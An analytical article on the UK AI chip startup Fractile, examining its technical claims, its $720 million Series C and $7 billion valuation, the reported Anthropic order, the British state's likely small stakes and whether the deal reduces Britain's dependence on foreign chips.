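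In a May blog post that SiliconANGLE quotes, Goodwin wrote of squeezing a month of work into a day and a weekend of computation into a coffee break. The first is a speed-up of 30 times and the second, assuming a 20-minute coffee break, is about 140 times, both well above "up to 10 times".

The cost claim is harder to believe than the speed claim. Faster memory cuts the cost per token when contexts are long, but does little for short questions in big batches, where arithmetic is the limit. Fractile would also need a much cheaper chip to be ten times cheaper for every workload. Doing without HBM could save money, but low yields could easily cancel the saving. Goodwin's November claim, at least as reported, includes no cost figure.

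In 2024 Fractile aimed for 20 times the performance per watt of any other system it knew of. When the Cabinet Office announced the state's investment, it wrote that the hardware would be faster, more energy efficient and less costly, but it gave no figures, which was sensible because there is nothing to measure yet.

### What exists today

In July 2024 Fractile had 14 employees and only computer simulations of its chip. Early in 2025 Goodwin told Flaherty that the company planned several test chips that year and would send the first design to a factory the following month. A test chip is a small piece of silicon used to try out a few circuits before anyone pays for the full design. By May 2026 the company had disclosed "simulation and small-silicon results", according to The Next Web, so at least one test chip seems to have come back from the factory. Fractile had not published any large-scale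 comparison with working GPUs.

Stanciuc writes that the November valuation rests on "technology and prototypes". Nobody has said publicly what the prototypes are or whether any of them has DRAM stacked on logic. Whether one does is probably the most useful thing an outsider could learn about Fractile now, because even a small working stack would answer many of the doubts about heat and bonding. The investors may well have seen one, since they could ask for test results privately before agreeing a price.

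Fractile has made more visible progress on software. Nexithon Technologies' *Fractile's $720M Series C and the UK bid for AI inference silicon* (2026) reports that the company has published a compiler, the program that translates an AI model into instructions for the chip. A poor compiler would leave the processor waiting even with very fast memory, so starting on it early is useful. Fractile also has to win over developers used to CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Goodwin told Kahn that Fractile's software could be simpler than CUDA, because much of CUDA makes up for GPUs not being designed for AI.

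Fractile has not named the factory that will make the chip or the company that will assemble the stack, according to Nexithon Technologies. Nexithon is a small technology site and not a strong source, but no other outlet has named these partners or a DRAM supplier. Fractile is hiring in Taipei, which would make sense if the manufacturer is Taiwanese. It may have signed contracts without announcing them, as chip companies often do. Computing reports that the new Bristol site is for fitting finished chips into larger systems and testing software, so it won't make the chips.

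The first chips are due in 2027. Goodwin has given that year since at least 2025, and Bloomberg heard the same about the chips Fractile has agreed to supply to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *A British AI-chip startup is raising at $6.5bn after an Anthropic deal*. It is a little odd that the date didn't change when the design did. Kahn notes that a new chip can take at least two years to reach full production. If Fractile chose stacked DRAM in the first half of 2025, soon after the interview with Flaherty, it could start volume production in the second half of 2027, as its investors reportedly expect. If it decided in early 2026, 2028 is more realistic, though it might deliver a few early units before then.

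In the 2025 interview that GIXtools reposted, Goodwin also hoped to be "sending a chip by the end of next year", which most likely means sending the finished design to the factory by the end of 2026. Fractile had not announced that step by early December. A factory usually needs several months to turn a design of this kind into working silicon, and stacking and testing add more time, so a delay of more than a few months would put the target of the second half of 2027 in doubt.

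## What the $7 billion valuation means

Fractile has not confirmed the $7 billion valuation, as Nexithon Technologies points out. The figure comes from unnamed people. Tabahriti cites one, and Stanciuc says the Financial Times got it from people familiar with the deal. Tabahriti and the Financial Times may have spoken to the same person, so the second report adds only a little support.

The government is the only party to the deal that has given a valuation on the record. The Cabinet Office wrote that the round "values the company at over £5 billion". Officials were in a position to know the price because two public bodies had just bought shares. At the exchange rate Reuters used, the statement implies a minimum of about $6.67 billion, which is consistent with the $7 billion figure (about £5.24 billion).

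| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Who stated it | Pre-money or post-money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August | $6.5 billion | People familiar with the talks, to Bloomberg, relayed by The Next Web | Pre-money |
| Shortly before 11 November | $6.5 billion (£4.8 billion) | The Telegraph, relayed by Telecompaper | Not stated |
| 11 November | $7 billion | A person involved in the deal, to Reuters | Not stated |
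| 11 November | $7 billion | People familiar with the deal, to the Financial Times | Not stated |
| 11 November | Over £5 billion | The government | Not stated |
| 12 November | $7 billion | HedgeCo.Net and Hart | Post-money |

### Before or after the new money

The $7 billion is probably a post-money valuation, meaning it includes the $720 million. HedgeCo.Net's *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* and Hart both use the term, but neither makes clear where it comes from, and reporters sometimes add it by habit. Bloomberg's pre-money figure of $6.5 billion from August is better evidence, because adding $720 million to it gives $7.22 billion, close to $7 billion. If the $7 billion were pre-money, Fractile's valuation would have risen by half a billion dollars since August, while the shares of listed chip companies were falling.

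The government's statement fits a post-money reading but doesn't prove it, because the pre-money reading also comes out above £5 billion:

| If the $7 billion is | Value before the new money | Value after it | In pounds | New investors' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-money | $6.28 billion | $7 billion | £5.24 billion | 10.3% |
| Pre-money | $7 billion | $7.72 billion | £5.78 billion | 9.3% |

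If the $7 billion valuation is post-money, the pre-money valuation is $7 billion minus $720 million, or $6.28 billion. The investors' combined stake is $720 million divided by $7 billion, or about 10.3%. Both results assume that all the money bought new shares and that everyone paid the same price per share.

If the assumptions hold, the investors own about a tenth of the company, and rounding in the valuation hardly changes that. A true post-money valuation between $6.75 billion and $7.25 billion would put their stake between 9.9% and 10.7%.

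If $100 million of the total went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares, the company would have received only $620 million. The investors would still own 10.3%, but the pre-money valuation would be $6.38 billion.

The assumption about a single price is more doubtful.

### Money at two prices

Bloomberg reported on 19 August that Fractile was in advanced talks to raise about $600 million at a pre-money valuation of $6.5 billion. According to The Next Web, the sources also said that the $600 million included some money invested at a lower valuation, and that details could still change.

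At least one detail changed, because Fractile ended up raising $720 million. The valuations also differ slightly. Bloomberg's two figures add up to $7.1 billion, or $7.22 billion with the larger raise, while the November reports give $7 billion. The gap could be due to rounding, or the investors may have negotiated the price down a little after August. But the cheaper money alone could explain it.

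For example, the invented company from earlier has 8 million shares and wants to raise $20 million. This time, one investor commits early and pays $5 a share for the first $10 million. Others then agree to pay $10 a share for the remaining $10 million.

| | Everyone pays $10 | Half the money comes in at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold at $5 | none | 2 million |
| Shares sold at $10 | 2 million | 1 million |
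| Average price of a new share | $10 | $6.67 |
| All shares after the round | 10 million | 11 million |
| Headline valuation, at $10 a share | $100 million | $110 million |
| New investors' stake | 20% | 27% |

The average price is $6.67 rather than $7.50, because the cheaper half of the money buys twice as many shares. The company has sold a larger stake for the same $20 million, yet its headline valuation is higher, because that figure is the top price multiplied by a larger number of shares. At the average price, the company would be worth about $73 million.

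The usual method of subtracting the amount raised from the headline valuation also overstates the value of the original shares. Subtracting $20 million from $110 million gives $90 million, but the original 8 million shares are worth only $80 million at $10 each.

Fractile's figures fit this pattern if the $6.5 billion valuation already included the shares sold at the lower price, so that only the money paid at the full price was added to it. Investors would then have paid $500 million at the full price, bringing the valuation to $7 billion, and the other $220 million at the lower price. (The May round also raised $220 million, but that is probably a coincidence.) Both valuations are rounded, so the split could easily be off by $100 million.

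Nobody has reported what the lower valuation was or who invested at it. If, hypothetically, investors had spent $220 million on shares at half the full price, the round's investors would own 13.4% of Fractile, and the average price they paid would value the company at about $5.4 billion. The discount could therefore matter much more than the difference between pre-money and post-money valuations.

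The Telegraph reported a valuation of $6.5 billion, with around $700 million raised, days before other outlets reported $7 billion. A post-money valuation of $6.5 billion would be about £4.87 billion, which is below the government's minimum, so the Telegraph's figure is most likely the pre-money valuation that Bloomberg reported in August.

### How much the price has risen since May

A company's post-money valuation goes up whenever it takes in cash, even if the price of its shares stays the same, so the gain on existing shares is the new pre-money valuation divided by the old post-money one. (This still slightly overstates the gain if the company issued shares to employees between the rounds, as startups often do.)

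Since the May valuation of around $1 billion could be either kind, the rise has a range:

| Pre-money valuation in the Series C | Rise if the May figure was post-money | Rise if the May figure was pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| $6.28 billion, from the $7 billion headline | 6.3 times | 5.1 times |
| $6.5 billion, from Bloomberg | 6.5 times | 5.3 times |

Hart gives the May valuation as $1.1 billion, without a source. If that was post-money, the price rose 5.7 times.

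In August The Next Web said the talks valued Fractile at "more than six times" its May level. This is right if the $1 billion May valuation was post-money and too high if it was pre-money. Nexithon Technologies' "seven times its May mark" is probably wrong in both cases, because dividing $7 billion by $1 billion counts the new investors' $720 million as a gain. It would be correct only if the $7 billion was pre-money and the $1 billion post-money.

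An early backer who owned 10% of Fractile before May and has bought no shares since would now own a little over 7%. On paper, the stake would have risen from between $78 million and $100 million to about $500 million.

Most of the rise happened in the three months between the May announcement and Bloomberg's report. The main reported news in that time was an order. Fractile did not release a product or publish test results for the full chip.

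### The Anthropic order

Bloomberg's sources said Fractile had reached an initial agreement to sell roughly $250 million of chips to Anthropic. Fractile intended to expand the contract later, but the two companies had not agreed on how much. The Next Web attributes the jump in valuation to this deal.

In the spring, before Fractile announced its May round, The Information reported that Anthropic and Fractile were in talks, citing two people who had spoken with Fractile's executives. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic in early talks to buy inference chips from UK startup Fractile* covered the talks while Fractile was still looking for $200 million at a valuation of just over $1 billion. The investors who paid the May price therefore probably knew that Anthropic might become a customer. By August the companies had reportedly reached an agreement that specified a sum.

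It is unclear how firm the agreement is. In November the Financial Times reported only that Anthropic had "expressed interest" in becoming an early customer, a much weaker claim than Bloomberg's. Both reports could be true if the agreement lets Anthropic withdraw when the chips arrive late or perform badly, which would be a sensible condition for a chip that doesn't exist yet. The Financial Times may also have spoken to more cautious people, or the deal may have shrunk after August.

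Both companies declined to comment on Bloomberg's report. Three months later, the Financial Times was still relying on unnamed people, which suggests that neither company had confirmed an order by then. Goodwin's LinkedIn post about the round, as EconoTimes reports it, covers the money, the lead investors and the plan to ship in 2027, but does not mention a customer.

Even a firm $250 million order would not justify the valuation by itself. Fractile's pre-money valuation in November was about $5 billion higher than its post-money valuation in May. That increase is 20 times the value of the order, and Fractile would also have to pay for manufacturing, memory and assembly out of the order's revenue.

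Anthropic's order is stronger evidence than an investor's praise if its engineers reviewed Fractile's simulations and test results before agreeing to buy. Anthropic runs some of the world's most heavily used models and knows what slows them down, and it could ask Fractile for results that outsiders never see.

But Anthropic had another reason to sign. Digital Today, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic expected to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on servers and chips and wanted more suppliers so it could negotiate better prices. It already uses chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, according to Tom's Hardware, and in April it expanded its deal with Google to 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity from 2027. A company that spends this much could save more than $250 million just by having a credible alternative to mention in negotiations, even if it wasn't confident that Fractile's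 chip would work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, based on its filing for a planned stock market listing. The reported order is about one three-thousandth of that. Fractile therefore has enormous room to grow with a single customer, but Anthropic has risked almost nothing. The order's size can't settle which of these matters more.

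Anthropic may also become a competitor. It is helping to design its own inference chip, reportedly to be made by Samsung, according to Martindale (2026) in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, published 12 days before Bloomberg's report on Fractile. Anthropic could use both chips, as it already uses several suppliers. But with its own chip, it would have less reason to follow a first order from Fractile with a very large one.

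### What would have to happen for the price to be fair

An investor can sensibly pay $7 billion for a company with no sales if there is some chance it will be worth far more. If, for example, Fractile had a one in five chance of succeeding and would otherwise be worth nothing, it would have to be worth $35 billion on success to justify that price, and more if investors want a return for waiting several years.

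Fractile would need sales of $3.5 billion a year to be worth $35 billion if the stock market valued it at ten times its annual sales, which is generous even for a fast-growing chip company. That equals 14 orders a year of the size Anthropic reportedly agreed to. Given what AI companies spend, Fractile could probably sell that much if its chip produced answers ten times faster than its rivals' chips, but probably not if the chip were only twice as fast and hard to manufacture.

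These odds are invented, and the investors will have their own estimates. If the chance of success were one in two, success would only have to be worth $14 billion to justify the $7 billion valuation. The valuation mostly reflects the investors' estimate of those odds, and outsiders have little evidence to judge it by until the chip runs.

### Why a headline valuation can be too high

A headline valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. This assumes that every share is worth the same, which is usually false. Founders and employees mostly hold ordinary shares, which are worth less than investors' preferred shares because they lack the right to be repaid first.

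Suppose the November investors have the right to be repaid first, and a chipmaker later buys Fractile for $1 billion. They would take back their $720 million, and everyone else would share the remaining $280 million despite owning about nine-tenths of the company. If all the shares were equal, the November investors would get only about $103 million. The right gets them more than equal shares would at any sale price below $7 billion.

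The right to be paid first is worth most in middling outcomes, such as a sale to a company that mainly wants the engineers. If Fractile fails completely, there will be little money to claim.

Finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured the effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They studied 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Using the terms in the companies' legal filings, they estimated what each class of share was worth and added up the results. The reported valuations were on average 48% higher than these estimates, and 14 were more than twice as high. Almost half of the companies (65) were worth less than $1 billion by these estimates.

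If Fractile's valuation were too high by the same 48%, the company would be worth about $4.7 billion. This is only a rough guide, because the 48% average includes companies that gave investors unusually strong protection, such as a guaranteed return if the company listed or a right to be repaid before all other investors. Fractile may have given its investors much less, particularly if several firms were competing to lead the round.

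Venture investors can reasonably reply that preferred shares normally turn into ordinary shares when a company lists, so their extra protection disappears in a successful listing. The more likely that outcome is, the less the special rights are worth and the closer the headline valuation is to the company's true value. Gornall and Strebulaev's estimates would also change with a different model of how risky the companies were.

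A headline valuation can be far too high when investors do have strong terms, as happened with the payments company Square. In 2014 Square sold shares at $15.46 each, for a headline valuation of $6 billion, and promised the buyers at least $18.56 worth of shares for each one they held if it listed. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that Square was worth about $2.2 billion at the time. When it listed a year later at $9 a share, it had to give those investors extra shares, which diluted the other shareholders.

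### A price from before the market fell

Fractile announced its round during a steep fall in technology shares. On 5 November, six days earlier, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). The PHLX index of chip stocks fell further, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

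Investors had probably settled the price before the worst of the market's fall, so the deal may not show that they stayed confident through it. Bloomberg reported the $6.5 billion figure in August, and the Telegraph was already describing a deal that was about to be announced. Once investors have signed, they normally can't pull out because the market has dropped. The implied pre-money valuation of $6.28 billion is 3% below the August figure, a difference small enough to be due to rounding.

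The price of a private share stays where the last funding round set it until somebody trades again, whereas the price of a listed share changes every few seconds. If the value of Fractile's business had fallen by a quarter, as the chip index did, the company would have been worth about $5.4 billion at the end of November, including the $720 million in cash. A startup with no sales could easily lose more of its value than an index of established companies. It could also lose less, because its prospects depend more on whether its chip works than on this year's demand for other companies' chips.

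Outsiders may get a new estimate of Fractile's value before it raises money again. American mutual funds must regularly publish valuations of what they own, including shares in private companies. If T. Rowe Price or BlackRock put Fractile shares into one of these funds, its filings will show what the manager thinks they are worth.

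## How large the state's stakes are

By early December, neither Sovereign AI nor the British Business Bank had disclosed how much it paid for its Fractile shares. Based on the sums they normally invest, they probably own about 1% of the company or less between them. This estimate is uncertain because the bank has exceeded its normal limit before.

The Cabinet Office announced the size of Fractile's round and the company's valuation, but not how much the state invested. It did the same 12 days later for Agon, a defence startup that Sovereign AI had backed together with the government's national security investment fund. *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) gives the size of Agon's round ($70 million) and its valuation ($450 million), but not how much either public fund invested. The omission of Sovereign AI's investment in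 Fractile is therefore probably routine.

The British Business Bank's silence is a little more surprising, because it often publishes its investments. On the same day as the Agon announcement, Business Quarter's *British Business Bank acquires £43m Oxford stake* (2026) reported what the bank had paid for shares in Oxford Science Enterprises. In April the bank disclosed its investment in the AI company Ineffable Intelligence, even though Sovereign AI also invested in that round. Fractile may have asked both public investors to keep their sums private, as companies sometimes do.

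### Sovereign AI's money

Sovereign AI is much the smaller of the two investors. The government started it in April 2026 as a £500 million venture fund. Its first equity investment was in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, according to the *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*.

In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget of 28 October, HM Treasury promised the fund an additional £60 million to invest directly in British AI companies. Koopman (2026) reports in *Budget 2026* that the Budget confirmed the sum. That would bring the total to £560 million.

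The Cabinet Office's Agon announcement, however, puts the increase at £140 million. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) lists three items that could explain the difference: the £60 million for direct investment, another £60 million for Sovereign AI's research and development procurement scheme, and £18 million for a chip design academy. They add up to £138 million, which rounds to £140 million. If that is the explanation, less than half of the increase is for buying shares.

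Sovereign AI gives its size as "£600M+" on its website, so it presumably counts some of the other money as well.

In early December the same website gave the fund's cheque size as £1 million to £10 million, though it has also shown a range of £1 million to £20 million. Sovereign AI also offers companies support that doesn't add to the state's shareholding, including up to a million hours of computing on public supercomputers, fast visas for staff, and awards and contracts of up to £10 million.

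Fractile is an unusual company for Sovereign AI. The fund describes its capital as "early-stage equity investment", and a $720 million Series C is not early by most standards, although the fund's website also lists every stage from "Pre-Seed to Growth", which does not exclude Fractile. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) explains that the fund does not aim to outspend larger economies and wants to concentrate its resources where Britain could win. A £10 million investment would have been less than 2% of Fractile's round, and the company could easily have raised that amount elsewhere.

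### The British Business Bank's money

The British Business Bank could afford a much larger stake. In a statement in UK Private Capital (2026), the bank says it has a financial capacity of £25.6 billion and about £2 billion a year for venture investing. Most of the £2 billion goes into funds that other people manage. The bank plans to invest about a fifth of it, or £400 million a year, directly in companies.

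The bank expects to make 14 to 18 new direct investments a year. Its first investment in a company is typically between £10 million and £40 million, and it may invest up to £75 million in one company over the long term.

Investments of this size are new for the bank. *British Business Bank puts UK scale-ups in 'fifth gear'* (Young, 2026) reports that it invested £188 million directly in the year to March 2026, up from £75 million the year before. The money went into 18 new and 18 follow-on investments, an average of about £5 million each. To reach £400 million a year with roughly the same number of deals, the bank has to invest much more in each one.

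The bank has acknowledged that small cheques achieve little in big rounds. In undated evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, a witness for the bank said that the most it could then invest was about £10 million, and that this was "not a material amount of money" in a £180 million round. The same proportion of Fractile's round would be £30 million.

Three other investments from 2026 give a better idea of what the bank might have done:

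| Company | Round | The bank's investment | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Quantum Circuits | £260 million Series C | £100 million | 38% |
| Quantum Motion | $160 million Series C | £40 million | About 33% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion seed round | $20 million | 1.8% |

The precedent for a very large investment by the British Business Bank is Oxford Quantum Circuits, which builds quantum computers. The bank invested £7 million in the company in 2022 and committed another £100 million in June 2026, well above the £75 million it gives as its long-term maximum. The investment firm Bullhound Capital led the June round, although the bank supplied more than a third of the money. So even though the bank didn't lead Fractile's round, that is only weak evidence that its stake is small.

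There are still good reasons to doubt that the bank invested £100 million in Fractile. Two investments of that size would use up half of its planned direct investment for the financial year. The bank also knew Oxford Quantum Circuits well after four years as a shareholder, but appears not to have invested in Fractile before. It has expanded its direct investing to help companies that struggle to raise large sums in Britain. Four big American venture firms led Fractile's round, so Fractile needed the bank's money less than most.

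Quantum Motion, another quantum computing company, received the largest first investment the British Business Bank normally makes. The bank published that figure too.

Ineffable Intelligence is the closest match to Fractile. *British Business Bank backs UK AI firm with USD $20m* (Bacudo, 2026) lists Sequoia, Nvidia, Google, Lightspeed and DST Global among Ineffable's other investors. Lightspeed and DST Global both later invested in Fractile. Both of the British state's investors took part in Ineffable's round, but nearly all of the money was private. If the British Business Bank also invested $20 million in Fractile, it owns about 0.29% of the company.

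### The report of "hundreds of millions"

Shortly before the announcement, Telecompaper, citing The Telegraph, reported that Sovereign AI was "investing hundreds of millions of pounds" in Fractile. Taken literally, this means that the fund's own investment, not just the whole round, was that large, which is very probably wrong.

"Hundreds of millions" means at least £200 million. That would be 36% of the £560 million Sovereign AI has to invest in companies, and 20 times the largest cheque on its website, which is £10 million (or ten times, using the higher range). The fund also has to cover six priority areas, from drug discovery to robotics, and support other chip companies.

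The £200 million figure doesn't fit the round either. It would be 37% of the roughly £540 million that Fractile raised, leaving at most £340 million for the four lead investors, or an average of £85 million each. Sovereign AI would then probably have been the largest investor, but Telecompaper describes it as one of several new investors.

Sovereign AI could have made an exception to its limit, as the bank did for Oxford Quantum Circuits. But the bank went over its limit by about 40%, counting the earlier £7 million, while Sovereign AI would have had to exceed its own by a factor of ten or more.

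If the bank had invested its normal maximum of £75 million and Sovereign AI £20 million, the state's total would be £95 million. The two would reach £200 million only if at least one of them had far exceeded its published limits.

Most likely, a source, reporter or editor mistakenly attributed the size of Fractile's whole round, hundreds of millions of pounds, to Sovereign AI, which was one of the investors.

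### What each sum would buy

The figures in the table below are calculated from the $7 billion (£5.24 billion) valuation, assuming it includes the new money. They are not reports of what anyone paid.

| Investment | Stake in Fractile | Share of the round | Why this sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 0.19% | 2% | Sovereign AI's largest cheque, and the bank's smallest usual first one |
| £20 million | 0.38% | 4% | The higher limit Sovereign AI's website has shown |
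| £40 million | 0.76% | 7% | The bank's largest usual first cheque |
| £75 million | 1.4% | 14% | The bank's usual maximum for one company |
| £100 million | 1.9% | 19% | What the bank committed to Oxford Quantum Circuits in June |
| £200 million | 3.8% | 37% | The least that "hundreds of millions" could mean |

If both investors kept to their usual ranges, the bank paid between £10 million and £40 million and Sovereign AI between £1 million and £10 million. Together they would own between 0.2% and just under 1% of Fractile. If Sovereign AI invested up to its higher limit of £20 million, they would own at most 1.1%.

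The stakes would be slightly smaller if the $7 billion valuation did not include the new money, in which case £10 million would buy 0.17%. They would be larger if the state was among the investors who reportedly paid a lower price. At half the full price, for example, £10 million would buy about 0.38%.

Oxford Science Enterprises, in which the bank bought the £43 million stake, was one of the three investors that led Fractile's seed round. If it still has its Fractile shares, the bank also has a small indirect interest in Fractile. The bank may own a little more through the venture funds it invests in.

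Buying shares in Fractile late cost the state a good deal of money. The law firm Travers Smith, writing about Sovereign AI, describes a model in which governments support companies in their risky early years and keep their shares as venture investors join later. Gains on a few very successful companies then cover the losses on all the failures. The state instead gave Fractile £5 million in research funding in 2024, which normally brings no shares, and bought shares only after the price had risen five- or sixfold in six months.

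At the May price, £10 million would have bought 1.1% to 1.3% of the company. The November round would have diluted that stake to 1.0% to 1.2%, more than five times the 0.19% that £10 million bought in November. Sovereign AI was a month old in May, so it had little chance to join that round. It may also have preferred to wait for more evidence, and by November Fractile had reportedly found a customer.

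A small stake can still make a decent profit. If Fractile were eventually worth $35 billion and issued no more shares, a £10 million investment would be worth £50 million. That would be a very good result for a £560 million fund but negligible for the public finances.

### What a small stake gives the state

A shareholder with 1% of the votes can't decide anything alone. Under British company law, most shareholder decisions need a simple majority. The most important ones, such as changing the company's constitution, need 75%, so a shareholder needs more than 25% of the votes to block them. The Companies Act 2006 lets holders of 5% of the voting shares require the directors to call a general meeting. At Fractile's valuation, 5% would cost about £262 million, so even a £200 million investment would be too small.

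Investors in private companies usually get their more useful rights through a shareholders' agreement. They negotiate for regular accounts, budgets and the right to buy into later rounds, though often only those with more than a certain number of shares get these rights. A smaller investor without a board seat can sometimes appoint an observer, who may attend board meetings and speak but not vote. Nobody has reported whether either public investor has any of these rights at Fractile.

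Information is probably the most valuable thing the state could get from its stake. Officials who see Fractile's accounts and test results would know much earlier than the public whether the chip works, which could help them decide whether to buy it or support the company again. But they would normally have to keep what they learned confidential, so outsiders would benefit little.

A stake of around 1% almost certainly wouldn't let the state stop a sale. Shareholder agreements in venture-backed companies usually contain a drag-along clause, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders force the rest to sell on the same terms. If the American investors and Goodwin accepted an offer from a foreign chipmaker, the two public investors would probably have to sell too, even if they wanted to keep Fractile British. They may have negotiated a veto, but neither they nor Fractile has mentioned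 one.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 allows ministers to block a takeover of Fractile, or impose conditions on it, if the takeover would threaten national security. They would have this power even if the state had never invested in the company.

Later rounds will also dilute the state's stake unless the public investors buy more shares. To keep 1% in a later $2 billion round, they would have to invest another $20 million. The bank's limits allow such purchases, since a company that first receives £40 million can receive another £35 million later. Sovereign AI, which writes cheques of £10 million, would find it harder.

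### Investing on the same terms as everyone else

British law limits how generous the state can be to a company it invests in. Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, public money normally counts as a subsidy if it gives a business an advantage it would not have got on market terms. If a public fund paid £10 million for shares worth £8 million, for example, the extra £2 million would be such an advantage. A subsidy can be legal, but the public body giving it has to show that it meets a set of principles, and a competitor can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review the decision.

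A public investor can avoid most of this by paying a market price. It usually shows that the price is fair by investing at the same time and on the same terms as private investors who are risking significant sums of their own. Economists and lawyers call this investing *pari passu*, Latin for "on an equal footing".

Fractile's two public investors, Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank, both say they aim to invest on commercial terms. Sovereign AI promises "Market terms" and tells founders it matches venture investors' terms. *Final report British Business Bank*, an official report that covers how the bank deals with subsidy law, explains that the bank tries to provide finance on commercial terms and does so in the large majority of its programmes. When the bank believes a particular investment would be a subsidy, it checks whether the investment complies with the Act.

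Four private firms led Fractile's round, and private investors almost certainly provided most of the money. If the state bought the same class of shares at the same price, it would be hard to argue that Fractile received a special favour. The state would also share any right the other new investors have to be repaid first if Fractile is sold for a low price.

The round reportedly had two prices. If some private investors paid less than the state, the phrase "the same terms as private investors" would need some explaining, because private investors would not all have had the same terms. There might be a good reason for the difference, such as that those investors had committed their money months earlier, when the risk was greater.

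Equal terms also limit what the state can ask for. Thrive and Lightspeed presumably didn't ask Fractile to promise a certain number of British jobs, or never to move abroad. Fractile could have agreed to such conditions for the state, but it had plenty of other investors and no obvious need to. It promised to spend £100 million in Britain nine months before the state bought shares, so that promise wasn't a new condition of this deal.

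### Where the figures could appear

The best place to find the size of the state's stakes is Companies House, the public register of British companies. A company that issues shares has one month to file a return giving the number of new shares, their class and the price paid for each. The return doesn't name the buyers. Their names appear in the confirmation statement, which a private company files at least once a year and which includes changes in who owns its shares.

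With both documents, anyone could work out what a public investor paid by multiplying the number of shares it owns by the price. If the return listed two prices for the same class of share, that would confirm that some investors had paid less, but it might then be unclear which price the state had paid.

An investor may be hard to identify if it holds its shares through a subsidiary or a nominee with an unfamiliar name. Shares in a foreign parent company would not appear, because that company would not file these documents in Britain. If Fractile files its next confirmation statement late in the year, the names may not appear until well into 2027.

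The bank's annual report for 2026/27 might also give a value for its stake in Fractile, or it might combine the stake with those in dozens of other companies. The bank's financial year ends in March, so the report should come out some months after March 2027. Sovereign AI's spending should appear in government accounts, where a single investment of £10 million could be even harder to find.

The government's public database of subsidies probably won't show how large the stakes are. Public bodies must list most subsidies above £100,000 there, but an investment on commercial terms is not a subsidy and does not have to be listed.

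A member of Parliament could ask how large the stakes are in a written question. Ministers have to reply, but they can decline to give a figure by citing commercial confidentiality. Members of the public can make a freedom of information request to the bank or the responsible department. The law lets public bodies withhold information if releasing it would harm someone's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

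That argument would be awkward for the bank because it has published what it paid for its stakes in Oxford Quantum Circuits, Quantum Motion, Ineffable Intelligence and Oxford Science Enterprises. It would have to explain why publishing the same information about Fractile would do more harm.

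## Whether the investment makes Britain less dependent on foreign chips

The state's purchase of Fractile shares will probably do little to make Britain less dependent on foreign chips. Fractile designs its chip in Britain, but foreign factories will almost certainly make it, and private investors would probably have funded the company anyway. A contract to buy Fractile's hardware is a better tool, and the government announced one on 6 December, less than four weeks after the funding round.

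### What "sovereign" can mean

Ministers said the investment would strengthen Britain's "sovereign capabilities". The phrase normally refers to a country's ability to obtain or make a critical technology without depending on decisions taken abroad. The government defines it more loosely, and a country could meet its definition while importing every chip it uses. When a parliamentary committee asked for a definition, Kendall (2025), then the technology secretary, replied that it meant giving the country whatever it takes to be "a global leader in AI".

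A chip can be British because engineers design it in Britain, because British shareholders own the company, because a British factory makes it, or because British buyers can be sure of getting it. Fractile's position is different on each:

| Question | Fractile's position | How British |
|---|---|---|
| Where do engineers design the chip? | Mainly London and Bristol, with some hiring in Taipei | Mostly |
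| Who owns the company? | Goodwin, early backers from several countries, and mainly American recent investors | Partly |
| Where will factories make it? | Fractile has named no factory or memory supplier, but both are almost certainly abroad | Hardly at all |
| Who can be sure of buying it? | The British government has a contract, and Anthropic reportedly has an initial agreement | Partly |

Even the design work depends on foreign companies. Fractile licensed a processor design for its earlier chip from the Taiwanese company Andes Technology, and most chip designers use software from a few suppliers based largely in the United States. In May 2025 the American government made those suppliers stop selling some of that software to China, and it lifted the ban in July. It could do the same to Britain, though this is unlikely because Britain is a close ally.

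Investors in Fractile's two 2026 rounds hold about 26% to 30% of the company at the reported valuations, and American firms led both rounds. A foreign-owned company can still be a British success in other ways. Sovereign AI's examples of "standout successes" are DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014, and Arm. SoftBank, a Japanese company, bought Arm in 2016 and still held about nine-tenths of it after listing it in New York in 2023.

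Manufacturing is Britain's weakest point. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Wccftech. Of the three big DRAM makers, two are South Korean and one is American. Nexithon Technologies says Britain has almost no leading-edge manufacturing and that its government wants to close the gap without building a factory. Britain's existing chip factories specialise in other products, such as parts that handle light or control power.

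### The government's argument

The Cabinet Office announcement of the Fractile investment contains an argument with four steps, though it doesn't number them:

1. Britain depends on fragile overseas supply chains for AI hardware.
2. A chip designed in Britain would reduce that dependence.
3. Public money helps a company like Fractile to grow in Britain.
4. If it grows in Britain, the jobs and profits will stay there.

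The argument for spending public money fails if any of its steps is false. For example, if private investors would have paid for a British chip anyway, Britain would get the same benefit without the state's investment. The shares might still make a profit, but that would be a different reason to buy them.

### Would a British design make supply safer?

Britain depends on a few foreign suppliers for chips, but foreign supply isn't always fragile. Britain imports many things it needs, usually because other countries make them better or more cheaply, and American chip companies want its business.

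The government largely accepts this. Its *UK AI Hardware Plan*, published in June 2026, promises to keep working with established global suppliers and rules out copying "every part of global supply chains". Sovereign AI likewise favours a "sovereign edge", concentrating on a few areas where British companies could become indispensable, over a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry. A minister quoted in Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* said the aim was to reduce "strategic dependency" in areas where Britain could realistically gain a comparative advantage.

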